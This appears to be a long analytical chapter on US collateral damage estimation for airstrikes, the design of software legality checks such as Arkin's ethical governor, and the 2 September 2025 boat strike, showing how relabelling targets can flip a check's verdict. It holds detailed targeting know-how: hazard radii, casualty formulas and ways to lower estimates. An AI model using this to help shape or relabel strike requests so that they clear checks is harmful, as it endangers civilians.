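The method's main tool is the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a given weapon poses more than an accepted risk to people or buildings. Weapons specialists work out the radii from test firings, observations in combat and computer models. The analyst looks up the radius and draws it around the aimpoint, or around the outline of the whole target, to mark the collateral hazard area. If the area contains no civilian or protected object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the case goes to the next level, where a closer analysis or tighter limits on the weapon may shrink the area.

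A radius has to allow for inaccuracy as well as for the explosion. Delivery error is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90% of weapons should land. Target location error is the distance from the recorded coordinates within which the target's true position lies 90% of the time. The method combines the two as a root sum of squares, which gives a smaller total than adding them, because independent errors seldom reach their extremes in the same direction at once.

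The numbers in this example are invented because the real tables are on a restricted network. If the delivery error is 8 metres and the location error is 6 metres, the total error is √(8² + 6²) = √100 = 10 metres. Suppose the weapon's harmful effects reach 40 metres. Under the instruction, the radius of the hazard area includes both the total error and the reach of the effects. The instruction doesn't give a formula, but the natural reading is to add the two, which gives 50 metres. A house 45 metres from the aimpoint is inside the hazard area, so the estimate is high.

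If a smaller warhead, or a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, cuts the reach of the effects to 25 metres, the radius falls to 35 metres and the house is outside it. The estimate is then low, but only if the attacker uses that warhead or fuze.

Where the measurement starts also matters. If the target is a building 20 metres across and the analyst measures from its outer wall, the same house is only 35 metres away. It still passes, but only because a radius equal to the distance counts as low.

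Better coordinates reduce the total error only slightly when the other error is larger. Halving the location error to 3 metres reduces the total from 10 to about 8.5 metres, and with the original weapon the house would still be inside the radius. A location error of 30 metres would have a much larger effect, raising the total error to 31 metres and the radius to 71 metres.

For a moving target, the estimate depends on how far the vehicle is from nearby houses when the weapon explodes. An analyst can draw the radius around each house along the expected route instead of around the vehicle. The estimate is high for any stretch of road inside one of those circles and low for the rest. Because nobody knows exactly where the vehicle will be, the analyst has to add a margin for its speed, the weapon's flight time and the delay before launch.

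### The five levels

At the first level, the analyst assumes almost nothing about the weapon, so the radius is large and the attacker can choose the weapon freely if the estimate is low. Each later level describes the attack more exactly and restricts it further.

| Level | What the analyst examines | Radius | What a low estimate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target, and everything protected around it | One radius covering nearly every conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
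| 2 | Guided weapons as a class | The largest radius of any guided weapon of that type | Guided weapons of that type |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead's radius, shorter if it explodes underground or inside the target | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, used as specified |
| 4 | The strength of neighbouring buildings | A radius for each warhead and type of building | That warhead, usually exploding underground or inside the target |
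| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | The radius from level 3 or 4 | An attack at times when the estimate is within a set limit |

Level 1 takes the most preparation because the later levels reuse its results. The analyst confirms the target's identification, outlines the target and checks that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst must also determine whether the target is "dual-use", meaning that it serves civilians as well as the enemy, and whether an attack could release chemicals, cause a flood or start an uncontrollable fire. If the latest imagery is more than 90 days old, the commander must be told about the extra risk.

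Cases do not always pass through the levels in order. Unguided bombs and shells skip level 2. If an outdoor object such as a market or a row of tents lies inside the level 3 area, the case goes straight to a casualty estimate, because level 4 assumes that people are indoors. Dual-use targets always require a casualty estimate, as do targets with involuntary or unwitting human shields, or shields whose status is unclear.

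### What the thresholds accept

A low estimate still leaves some risk. At levels 1 to 3, the radius is the distance at which the chance of a serious wound falls below 10% for a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform on open, rolling ground. A serious wound incapacitates the person and requires treatment at a medical facility. The radius is based on the risk to a soldier rather than to a child or a hospital patient.

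The threshold also applies to each person separately. If ten people each faced an independent 9% risk, the chance that at least one would be seriously wounded would be about 61%. The risk at the edge of the area is usually below 9%, because the radius includes an allowance for a miss in that direction. Still, a crowd just outside the edge is in more danger than the word "low" suggests, and the first four levels do not distinguish a crowd from a single passer-by.

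Level 4 measures damage to buildings instead of wounds. The threshold is less than 1% structural damage from blast, on the theory that people indoors are mostly killed or injured when the building fails. Bombs have to explode underground or inside the target so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. The instruction gives the threshold once as less than 1% damage and once as less than a 1% probability of damage. These are different quantities, and a programmer would have to find out which one the tables use.

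Level 4 also assumes that civilians are indoors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defend this assumption by saying that nobody can predict where moving people will be. That may be a good reason to leave them out of a calculation, but there may still be people in the street. The instruction partly compensates by requiring a casualty estimate to include people outdoors whose presence can be predicted from intelligence, such as the crowd at a football match or a parade.

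### Changing the attack to reduce the harm

Analysts and weapons planners can lower an estimate in five ways: delaying the fuze so that the warhead explodes underground or inside the target, setting the warhead to explode in the air, restricting the direction of approach, accounting for walls or other structures that shield civilians, or moving the aimpoint. Most of these techniques reduce some effects but not others. An explosion in the air spares nearby buildings but exposes anyone outdoors to more fragments. An underground explosion stops fragments but throws debris out of the crater.

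Under these restrictions, a smaller or buried warhead may fail to destroy the target, and an aircraft limited to one direction of approach may have to fly past air defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the levels as a balance between collateral damage, mission success and the safety of the attacking force, with the last two harder to achieve at each successive level.

This part of the method corresponds closely to the precautions in Article 57, except that the procedure stops at the first low estimate, whereas the law requires the least harmful feasible option. If two warheads would both achieve the aim and both have low estimates at level 3, the analyst does not have to compare them. Software could test every available combination of warhead, fuze and aimpoint in seconds and list those that achieve the aim with less risk. A legality check that covers precautions should include this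 comparison, because a low estimate alone does not show that the attacker considered the alternatives.

### Estimating casualties

The casualty estimate at level 5 multiplies three numbers:

casualty estimate = affected floor area × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The instruction uses square feet for area and gives population per 1,000 square feet, so its version of the calculation first divides the area by 1,000. The analyst multiplies a building's length, width and number of floors to get the total floor area, then estimates, to the nearest 5%, what share of it lies inside the hazard area.

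The population figure comes from a table that each regional command maintains. The table lists densities for homes, schools, hospitals, shops and other buildings by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. These are standard maximum densities, so they tend to be high. Analysts can replace them with better figures from current observation, but those figures are valid only while the observation continues.

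The casualty factor is the fraction of people in the affected area whom the attack is likely to kill or injure. It is either 1.0 or 0.25. For a building near the target, the factor is 0.25 if only the outer half of the radius reaches it, and 1.0 if any part of it is within the inner half. The factor is also 1.0 for people in an outdoor area inside the level 3 radius and for people in the affected part of a dual-use target.

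Suppose a block of flats has 1,200 square metres of floor, and half of that floor area lies inside the hazard area, entirely in the outer half of its radius. At night the table gives 0.02 people per square metre, or about 1.9 per 1,000 square feet. The affected 600 square metres then hold 600 × 0.02 = 12 people, and the estimate is 12 × 0.25 = 3 casualties.

If one corner of the block lay within the inner half, the factor for the whole affected area would be 1.0 and the estimate would be 12. Moving the aimpoint by a metre could therefore quadruple the estimate while hardly changing the danger to anyone inside. The real risk falls gradually with distance, but a tired analyst can apply two fixed values more consistently. Software does not need this simplification, but if it has to follow the official method, it can at least warn the commander when a building is close to the dividing line.

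To see how the method treats the target itself, suppose the clinic is open and intelligence has confirmed a command post upstairs. The clinic will normally be on the no-strike list, and outside emergencies only the regional commander or a delegate can change its status. Once its status has been changed, the building counts as dual-use and requires a casualty estimate whatever bomb the officer chooses. If each of its two floors measures 25 by 11 metres, the total floor area is 550 square metres. With the whole building inside the radius and a night-time density of 0.02, the estimate is 550 × 0.02 × 1.0 = 11, the figure already used for the clinic.

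By default, the method counts everyone in a dual-use building as a civilian. If observers could show that four of the eleven people were enemy officers, the estimate would fall to seven. For a daytime attack, with a density of 0.06, the estimate for the same building would be 33 instead of eleven.

Finally, the analyst adds up the figures for all affected buildings and outdoor areas, separately for day, night and any special event. The total also includes known human shields and any specialist estimates for chemical releases or flooding. The analyst then rounds it up to a whole number. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody should present the result as a precise casualty count. The method omits factors such as unpredictable passers-by, weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions.

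### From worksheet to software

People can do all of this by hand. The Joint Targeting School trains analysts in five days, and they must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam to qualify. Candidates have 105 minutes for the practical exam if they use a calculator and 90 minutes if they use an electronic worksheet. The course materials include a program for the same task, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation software, but the course's one-hour introduction to automation comes after the exams and does not count towards them.

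Software can therefore already do the physical half of an effects check. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reports that the Pentagon has built this program into a newer tool that automates more of the process. Neither the method nor these tools determine whether an attack is lawful.

Automation would probably help most when time is short. When a target may soon disappear, forward observers, air controllers and aircrew make what the instruction calls field estimates, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method that can increase risk. Field estimates normally exclude level 4. Commanders should ensure that the approval chain includes a certified analyst. A program with the right tables and current data on the surrounding buildings could run the full calculation in the same few minutes.

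### The casualty cut-off value

In the 2015 edition, the outcome at level 5 depended on a number called the noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. The President or the Secretary of Defense set it for each operation, or the regional commander did if they gave no guidance. A casualty estimate was "low" if it was at or below the cut-off and "high" if it was above. If it was high, the target went to the Secretary of Defense or the President for a decision, unless they had delegated that power.

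With a cut-off of 15, the attack on the clinic would be rated low at night, with 11 expected casualties, and high by day, with 33. The analyst would mark it "Night attack only". A cut-off of zero would make the rating high at any hour, and a cut-off of 40 would make it low at any hour, even though the bomb would probably kill or injure everyone in the building. The cut-off changes the level of approval required but not the predicted harm at a given hour, so it would be a mistake for a program to treat "low" as "lawful".

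Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who headed a cell operating Predator drones in 2001, told Defense Daily that the cut-off grew out of a strike that was stopped on the first night of the war in Afghanistan. His cell had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer blocked the strike because four unidentified people were standing nearby. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and four people were near the target, the commander could go ahead without an argument. The cut-off therefore began partly as a way to settle legal objections quickly, although it later became known mainly as a restraint.

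The cut-off was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules became looser at the end of 2016. It also varied by target, with Gersten giving 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. The cut-off therefore reflected military advantage, but only through broad categories that officials had fixed before anyone knew the circumstances of a particular strike.

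The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using cut-off values in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine because they were not effective or useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, saying that a cut-off forces officials to discuss how many civilian casualties they will accept. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians. The article gives no figures, and a low cut-off usually comes with other signs of caution from senior leaders, so its separate effect is hard to measure. The retired general David Deptula argued that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

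Gersten's experience raises doubts about how much the higher approval achieved. When a strike in the war against Islamic State required a cut-off of about 15, he would call General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's recollection, and it cannot show how many strikes officers dropped or redesigned to avoid making the call. But if Austin approved every request, the calls served more to inform him of strikes than to have him review them.

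Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting in 2003 and now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, raised another objection to the cut-off. He said that the Pentagon has not checked its estimates against actual deaths, and that a limit based on an unreliable number served little purpose. He also said that a broader programme of training, planning, investigation and compensation had replaced the cut-off. That programme may well protect more people overall, but it has no rule for when a strike must be decided by someone more senior. Because edition E is not public, outsiders cannot tell what now separates low from high at level 5, or whether a numerical limit has returned.

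A designer can still use a threshold to decide which cases go to a more senior officer. The threshold should be separate from the legal test, so that changing it affects who reviews an attack but not what the software reports about the attack's legality.

### From a casualty estimate to a judgement of proportionality

A casualty estimate leaves out the military advantage and also measures the harm incompletely. It adds deaths and injuries together, so eleven people with broken bones count the same as eleven dead, and it excludes damage to civilian property, which Article 51 treats as harm in its own right. Two attacks with the same estimate can therefore differ in expected harm.

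The method is also cautious by design, whereas the legal test concerns the harm that "may be expected". The tables round radii upwards, use the least accurate guidance system for each guided warhead and assume maximum population densities. This suits planners who want to avoid unpleasant surprises. In a legality check, it could lead the software to block lawful strikes, because the military advantage would be compared with a deliberately high estimate of harm. The method also leaves out some kinds of harm, so its estimates are not necessarily too high overall. It is safer to give the commander a central estimate and a range than a single cautious number.

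The Joint Chiefs of Staff require regional commanders to use the method when they assess proportionality, but state that the estimate is "not the only input" to the decision. Other factors, such as the aims of the operation and the danger to friendly forces, may outweigh it. The Joint Chiefs also say that the method should not be the only reason to delay firing on a lawful military target, and that it does not reduce or add to anyone's obligations under the law of war. CICDE's *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), from the French forces' joint doctrine centre, similarly presents the method as an aid to decisions rather than a set of restrictions.

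Software that automatically refused every attack with a high estimate would block some lawful attacks, and the US instruction rules out using the method this way. Automatically approving every attack with a low estimate would be worse. With a cut-off of 15, the estimate for the clinic could count as low even if the target were a single radio, or if nobody had given the warning that Article 13 requires.

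The instruction already requires analysts to tell commanders about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the measures they use to reduce harm. An effects check could similarly report the casualty estimate for the planned hour along with the age of the imagery, the source of the population density and the condition that would change the estimate most. For the clinic, the estimate might be 11 casualties at two in the morning and 33 at noon, based on a standard density rather than observation of the building.

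Most attacks will have no casualty estimate, because the procedure calculates one only at level 5. An attack that receives a low estimate at level 3 has no known civilian object inside its hazard area, but nobody has estimated how many people it might harm. Software that adds up expected casualties over a campaign should record such cases as "not estimated" rather than zero, because otherwise a hundred strikes with a small risk each would appear to carry no risk.

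## Finding where wording still enters a check on effects

To pass or block an attack, software needs a casualty estimate as well as information about what the target is and how much civilian harm its destruction could justify. People usually supply the last two in words, and different wording can reverse the decision even when the strike's physical effects are the same.

### A formal definition

Let *a* stand for the physical settings of an attack: the aimpoint, weapon, fuze, direction of approach and time. Let *s* stand for the state of the world around the target, including the buildings and the people in them, and *w* for the wording of the request. A check with verdict *V* is invariant to rephrasing if

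*V*(*w*, *a*, *s*) = *V*(*w′*, *a*, *s*)

for every pair of wordings *w* and *w′*. The settings and the world are the same on both sides, and only the words differ.

Predicted harm *D* meets this condition automatically, because it depends on *a* and *s* alone. The verdict may not. A simple effects check passes an attack when the target's label is a lawful one and

*D*(*a*, *s*) ≤ *L*

where *L* is the harm limit, the highest casualty estimate the check accepts for a target of that value. If the label and the value come from the request, they depend on *w*, and so does the verdict.

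Suppose the block of flats in the earlier casualty example is twice as crowded, so the estimate is 6 instead of 3. The check uses a limit of 2 for "low value" targets and 10 for "high value" ones. An officer who rates the enemy post next door "low value" will have the request rejected. If the officer changes "low" to "high" and resubmits, the request passes, even though the bomb and the hour are the same.

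With these limits, the rating determines the verdict whenever the estimate is between 3 and 10. An attack with an estimate of 1 passes under either rating, and one with an estimate of 15 fails under either. Wording therefore determines the verdict only in the hard cases. The law sets no such limits, but in practice the US used similar cut-off values, which also varied with the importance of the target.

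Wording can also affect *D* itself. The US method takes population density from a table sorted by building type, and the analyst has to choose which label fits the building. If the analyst enters "warehouse" for the block of flats, and the table gives warehouses a twentieth of the density of flats at night, the estimate falls from 6 to 0.3, which rounds up to 1. The attack now passes even against a "low value" target.

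A check that blocks every request is perfectly invariant but not accurate. An invariant check can still use information from what people write. If an officer mentions that the clinic is still seeing patients, that is evidence about *s*, and the check should update its record and run the estimate again. With the updated record, every wording of the request should get the same verdict.

### Arkin's ethical governor

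The ethical governor is probably the best-known design for an effects check. Roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built it in 2009 with US Army funding. It sits between an armed robot's controller and its weapons, and either permits or blocks each proposed attack. The prototype ran only in simulation, with invented weapon data, but the team published its logic in enough detail to trace where each input comes from.

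The governor's rules are constraints, each either a prohibition or an obligation. Each constraint has a plain-language description for human readers and a logical formula for the machine. For example, the prohibition on attacks near cultural property has the formula "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark", where "discriminated" means the system has identified the target with enough certainty. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in a long-term store, while each mission's rules of engagement go into a short-term one.

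Before an attack, the governor turns data from sensors, maps and the mission plan into true-or-false statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It then tests the constraints and suppresses the attack if the formula of any prohibition is true. Arkin's design doesn't allow a robot to kill merely because nothing forbids it, so at least one obligation must also be true, meaning that the mission orders require the attack.

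An attack that satisfies the constraints goes on to the proportionality algorithm:

1. Choose the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. Go through every position from which that weapon would do so, and discard those that break a prohibition.
3. For each remaining position, calculate the expected casualties and structural damage, and keep the position with the least.
4. Compare that harm with the military necessity of the target. If it is acceptable, fire from that position.
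5. If it is too high, or no position is left, repeat with a less effective weapon. If there are no weapons left, hold fire.

Steps 2 and 3 are mostly physical. Step 4 relies on a rating of military necessity from 1 to 5, which the governor looks up in this table:

| Military necessity | Highest collateral damage permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

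Because "High" is the top category, no amount of harm is too much at step 4 for a target rated 5. Whoever enters that rating switches off the proportionality test and leaves only the prohibitions. The rating also affects the choice of weapon, because the search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result. A higher rating therefore makes it more likely to stop at the largest bomb. Article 57 calls for the least harmful feasible option, but the algorithm looks for that only among the firing positions for one weapon.

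### Two demonstrations

In the first demonstration, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes to attack, the governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and the prohibition suppresses the attack. The scene re-creates a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

The verdict depends on that classification. The prohibition mentions buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, and historic monuments, but not burial grounds. Someone decided that a cemetery belonged on the list. If the map had shown an open field, the governor would have had no landmark to protect and gone on to its other tests, even though the same people were standing in the same place.

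In the other demonstration, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor searches for a position from which a 500-pound guided bomb would destroy the convoy and spare both buildings. It finds one and permits the attack, though the people in the taxi may die.

This outcome depends on the military necessity rating. Arkin's team rated the targets 2, which allows low collateral damage. At 1, the taxi would have ruled out the bomb, and the governor would have had to try a weaker weapon or hold fire. The team called the necessity "relatively low" when setting up the mission and "moderate" when describing the convoy. The inconsistency did no harm in a simulation, but a planner who heard "moderate" might well enter 3, the middle of the scale, which allows medium damage. Two officers could read the same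 intelligence, choose different adjectives and give the governor different limits.

### What the governor senses and what people type in

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a companion program that briefs the operator before a mission and records who accepted responsibility for it. Their account shows how much of the governor's information people supply in advance.

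| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Position and class of a possible target, with a certainty score | Sensors during the mission |
| Certainty required before an attack | People, before the mission |
| Hospitals, cemeteries and other landmarks | Sensors, maps and outside intelligence, using categories that people chose |
| Kill zones, the areas where the robot may fire | People, before the mission |
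| Classes of target that it must attack | People, before the mission |
| Legal prohibitions | People, before the mission |
| Harmful radius of each weapon | People, from reference data |
| Military necessity, and the damage allowed at each level | People, before the mission |

Only the first row depends mainly on sensing, and even there people decide which classes exist. A camera can detect a pickup truck with four armed men in it, but whether that is an "enemy convoy", a militia that has changed sides or a farmer's guards depends on definitions that someone wrote beforehand.

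Typed inputs can be justified, because the law requires a human judgement about military advantage and it is better to have that judgement on record than hidden in a sensor's software. The concern is who may enter it and how easily they can change it, and the design controls this unevenly. Arkin and colleagues guard the override closely. One operator can stop the robot from firing, but making it fire against the governor's advice takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off each rule that the attack would break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The researchers add that it may be wise to leave out this kind of override.

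They describe no comparable rule for rating military necessity. The operator has to acknowledge an explanation of how the mission establishes necessity, but this only requires reading it and agreeing. Someone who wants to hit the convoy despite the taxi could find a second person to authorise an override and face the lawyers afterwards, or could enter a necessity rating of 2 instead of 1 when planning the mission.

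*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, uses the convoy again. They propose simulating many variants of each mission and scoring how well a weapon complies with the law, where 1 means minimal compliance as a military lawyer defines it. Moving the taxi would test the sensed inputs. The same simulator could vary the necessity rating without changing the scene, which would show how often the rating alone determines whether people die.

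### A weapon that can only hold fire

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a much narrower system, which they call "minimally just" AI. People still decide whether an attack is lawful, and the weapon only checks for what it must not hit, chiefly protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites and people who are surrendering. If it detects any of these, it does not go through with the attack.

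This design needs no rating of military value, so the requester has few ways to influence it through wording. Calling the clinic a "command node" would not change the result if there were a red cross on the roof or the building were on the weapon's list of protected sites. The weapon can also use evidence from the last seconds before impact, when nobody is rewriting the request.

A weapon that checks only for protective symbols ignores proportionality. It would allow an attack on an unmarked block of flats whether the attack was expected to cause 6 casualties or 60. It can also block lawful attacks. If enemy officers take over a clinic and ignore a proper warning, the clinic loses its legal protection but may still display its red cross. If the attacker can get around this with a setting marked "protection lost", the check depends on wording again, because the weapon accepts the attacker's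 description of the clinic. An enemy who knows how the weapon works can also paint red crosses on ammunition stores, which is illegal but cheap.

A designer could still use such a weapon as a last safeguard, since it fails in different ways from a governor that calculates harm. People with no symbol to display would still need the calculation to protect them.

### The second strike of 2 September 2025

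The US campaign against boats that the government says carry drugs includes a real case of one strike being described in several ways. In the campaign's first attack, on 2 September 2025, US forces hit a speedboat in the Caribbean, killing nine people and leaving two alive on a floating piece of the hull. A later strike killed those two. According to press reports that Maurer discussed, their deaths resulted from an order by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to "kill them all".

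Admiral Frank Bradley, the officer in charge, has since given a different account in closed briefings to members of Congress on 4 December 2025, which Lillis, Bertrand and Britzky describe in the CNN report *Survivors clinging to capsized boat didn’t radio for backup*. Lawmakers who attended said Bradley told them that Hegseth had given no such order. Bradley and command centre staff discussed what to do for 41 minutes as they watched the two men struggle to turn the wreck over. Bradley consulted the military lawyer on duty, who judged that a second strike would be legal, and then ordered it.

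The men had been waving, and CBS News' *Survivors of Sept. 2 boat strike were waving before second attack* quotes a source familiar with the video who thought they could have been calling for help or trying to ward off another strike. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) cites an official who said that Bradley did not take the gesture for a "two-arm surrender". Whether the gesture counted as surrender matters less because the law also protects the shipwrecked, who need only be helpless and refrain from hostile acts.

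Later that month the Pentagon opened a chatbot called GenAI.mil to its staff. Within minutes, according to Wilkins, in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was*, a user asked it about a hypothetical commander who orders a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs. Two survivors cling to the wreckage, and the commander orders another missile "to blow up the survivors". The user asked whether any of this violated Pentagon policy. The chatbot replied that several of the actions would, that the order to kill the survivors was "unambiguously illegal", and that a service member would have to disobey it. At first the only evidence of this exchange was a screenshot on Reddit, but the news site Straight Arrow News then found a military source with access to the chatbot who had received a similar answer.

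In the user's version, the survivors are the target. Officials have given at least three other versions. Bradley's command said in briefing papers for the White House that the aim was to sink the boat and remove a hazard to other vessels. The Washington Post described the papers, and Outside the Beltway's *Hegseth Ordered ‘No Quarter’ for Drug Boats* quotes them. In September, defence officials told congressional staff that the survivors had seemed to be radioing for help, which might have let them continue smuggling. Bradley acknowledged in December that the men could not have made a distress call. Lillis and colleagues report that he said he had ordered the strike to destroy what remained of the vessel, because the cocaine still inside seemed to be keeping part of it afloat and the survivors could hypothetically have drifted to safety and resumed trafficking.

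| Description | Target | The two men |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question to the chatbot | The survivors | Shipwrecked, and attacked on purpose |
| Hazard to shipping | The wreck | Not mentioned as a target |
| Radioing for help | The survivors | Still taking part in the operation |
| Remaining cocaine | The wreck and its cargo | Incidental deaths, or smugglers who might resume |

### What each check would have had to work with

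A wording check would very probably have blocked the user's version, as the chatbot did, because it was an easy case. NewsNation's *Video shows survivors killed in follow-up strike, alarming lawmakers* reports that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives firing on shipwreck survivors as an example of a "clearly illegal" order. The user's question almost repeated that example and spelled out the survivors, the wreckage and the intention. The chatbot's answer shows that the model could match a rule to a plain description of a violation, which the refusal tests had already suggested.

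An order to "sink the remaining hull section, hazard to navigation" contains none of those cues, and on its own it gives a model little basis for objecting. The lawyer on duty had much more information because people in the command centre were watching the video, so if the lawyer's approval was a mistake, missing facts do not explain it.

An effects check would have predicted the same harm under all four descriptions. Two people were clinging to a piece of wreckage, and a missile aimed at it would almost certainly kill both. Casualty estimates are seldom more reliable than that. But reaching a verdict would still have required deciding how to label the men and how to value the target.

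The harm to protected people is 2 if the men were shipwrecked or civilians, and 0 if they were fighters still in action and therefore lawful targets. Rephrasing the request does not change the prediction of who will die, but it can change the count of *protected* people among the dead unless something other than the request establishes their status.

The value is just as open to argument. The Intercept (2025) reports that a classified Justice Department opinion treats the drugs as a military objective because selling them brings in revenue, and treats the people on board as collateral damage whose deaths can be excused under a proportionality analysis. If the cargo is valued highly enough, two deaths count as proportionate. The real advantage looks small. Bertrand, in *Boat at center of double-tap strike controversy was meeting vessel*, reports that, according to Bradley, the boat was due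 to transfer its drugs to a larger vessel bound for Suriname, and US forces could not find that vessel. Anderson and Orpett (2025), in *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike*, doubt that anyone could reasonably expect cocaine on a wrecked, drifting hull to get back to the gang, let alone reach the United States.

They also reject the idea that the men were still in the fight. Almost any wounded or shipwrecked combatant might be rescued and return to action, so if that possibility were enough, the protection would cover almost nobody. This objection holds even if one accepts that the United States is at war with drug gangs.

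Comparing alternatives would have avoided much of the argument about labels. If a ship or helicopter could reach the men, US forces could pick them up and then sink the wreck. This would remove both the hazard and the cocaine, and estimated deaths would be 0 instead of 2. The Intercept notes that US forces rescued two survivors after a strike on 16 October and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Software can make this comparison if it is given the aim of the strike, without a rating of how much the aim is worth. It would fail to find a better option only if the aim were to kill the men, and the requester would then have to state that aim.

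### How labels changed the count

Later reporting has made the problem of status larger. *Total Whitewash* (The Intercept, August 2026) cites two government officials who said that an unreleased Pentagon report counts no civilians killed in the 2025 boat strikes, which killed more than 120 people. The disagreement is about whether the dead were civilians, not how many people died.

The administration has defined that status very broadly. The Intercept reports that Pentagon briefers have said forces need not positively identify everyone they kill, only show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an "affiliate". Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* criticises a Justice Department memo that counts "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as direct participation in hostilities, which would make a civilian lose protection from attack. Under that definition, an effects check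 could predict eleven deaths on a boat and still put expected civilian harm at zero.

The definition may have covered people with no role in smuggling. Turse (2026), in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, reported that a senior officer had acknowledged in a classified briefing that some of the people killed on 2 September may have been victims of human trafficking. A program that labeled the boat "narco-terrorist" would have given them the same label.

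*Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026) counts 67 boats and 221 deaths in official announcements up to mid-July 2026. The campaign continues, and *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports another strike on 30 November. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the strikes followed the military's six-phase targeting cycle, but Newsday (2026) reports that the review will not cover their legality. Adam Smith, the Democrat about to take over the House Armed Services Committee, has promised a wider inquiry, according to *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret* (Raw Story, 2026).

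### Where the law already prefers facts to labels

Lawyers faced the same difficulty long before software developers did, and in several places they replaced a label with a test of fact. Treaties before 1949 mostly referred to "war", which let a government argue that its fighting was not war. Japan, for example, called its 1937 invasion of China an "incident". Common Article 2, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, applies them to declared war and to "any other armed conflict" between states, even if one side does not recognise a state of war.

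The *Tallinn Manual* is a non-binding study by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It takes a similar approach to computer operations, defining a cyber attack as one that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Under this definition, code that opens the floodgates of a dam above a town is an attack even if the order calls it "network maintenance", while copying an enemy's files is not, however aggressive the operation's name.

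The experts still disagreed about what counts as "damage". Most would include a loss of function if the repair requires replacing physical parts. But they debated the rule in general, before any particular operation and with no stake in its approval. An officer choosing between "low value" and "high value", by contrast, decides a similar question of meaning with one strike in mind.

The test for an armed conflict between a state and an armed group is also factual. Anderson and Orpett explain that it requires protracted violence and an organised group. President Trump "determined" that the United States was in such a conflict with the drug cartels, but US intelligence reportedly judged that Tren de Aragua, the gang named as the target on 2 September, was too decentralised to have a coherent command. Anderson and Orpett add that the terrorist designations officials cite govern sanctions and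 give no authority to use force. Most states likewise judge whether a country has suffered an armed attack by the "scale and effects" of the violence.

Common Article 2 was aimed at governments that denied being at war to escape the law's limits. In the boat campaign, a government instead asserts that it is at war and so claims the permission to kill that comes with it. A factual test works against both. Just Security concludes that the law of war does not apply to the boats, and that even if it did, the drugs, the vessels and the people on board would not have been lawful targets. A legality check that begins with distinction and proportionality assumes an armed conflict, so its designers should record who determined that one existed and on what facts.

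### Taking labels and values from someone else

The obvious remedy is to stop the requesting officer from supplying the inputs that decide the request. The officer would identify the target by its identification number, without describing it. The check would then use a label and a value that separate intelligence staff had already recorded for that target, and the officer could not edit either.

The system has to allow changes to a target's recorded value, because a minor bridge becomes important on the day an enemy column needs to cross it. Arkin's two-key rule could apply here, so that raising a value would require a second authorised person, a stated reason and an entry in the log. Whoever rates the target should also do so before seeing the casualty estimate, because a rater who knows that the estimate is 6 and that "high value" allows 10 can choose the rating that clears the strike.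 The commander would still weigh both figures in the end.

A second person adds little if both people work from the same premise. On 2 September the commander and the lawyer had separate duties, but if both accepted that drugs were military objectives and smugglers were combatants, each could confirm the other's conclusion without testing it. When a label comes from a legal opinion issued higher up, the check's output should cite that opinion so that a reviewer can see which part of the verdict rests on a premise the software did not test.

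Software can also check the same attack under every label and value anyone might plausibly claim, which takes almost no extra time. For the block of flats, the output would be "estimate 6; passes only if the target is high value". For the second boat strike, it might be "two deaths; passes only if the men are still fighting, or if the remaining cargo is worth two protected lives". The commander then has to commit to a specific claim that an investigator can examine later.

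### Approving one exact attack

Wording can also enter the check through the approval, as it does through labels. If the approval is for "the strike on the command node", a crew may later change the fuze, the bomb or the hour and believe the approval still holds. Delaying the attack from night to noon would raise the estimate for the clinic from 11 to 33.

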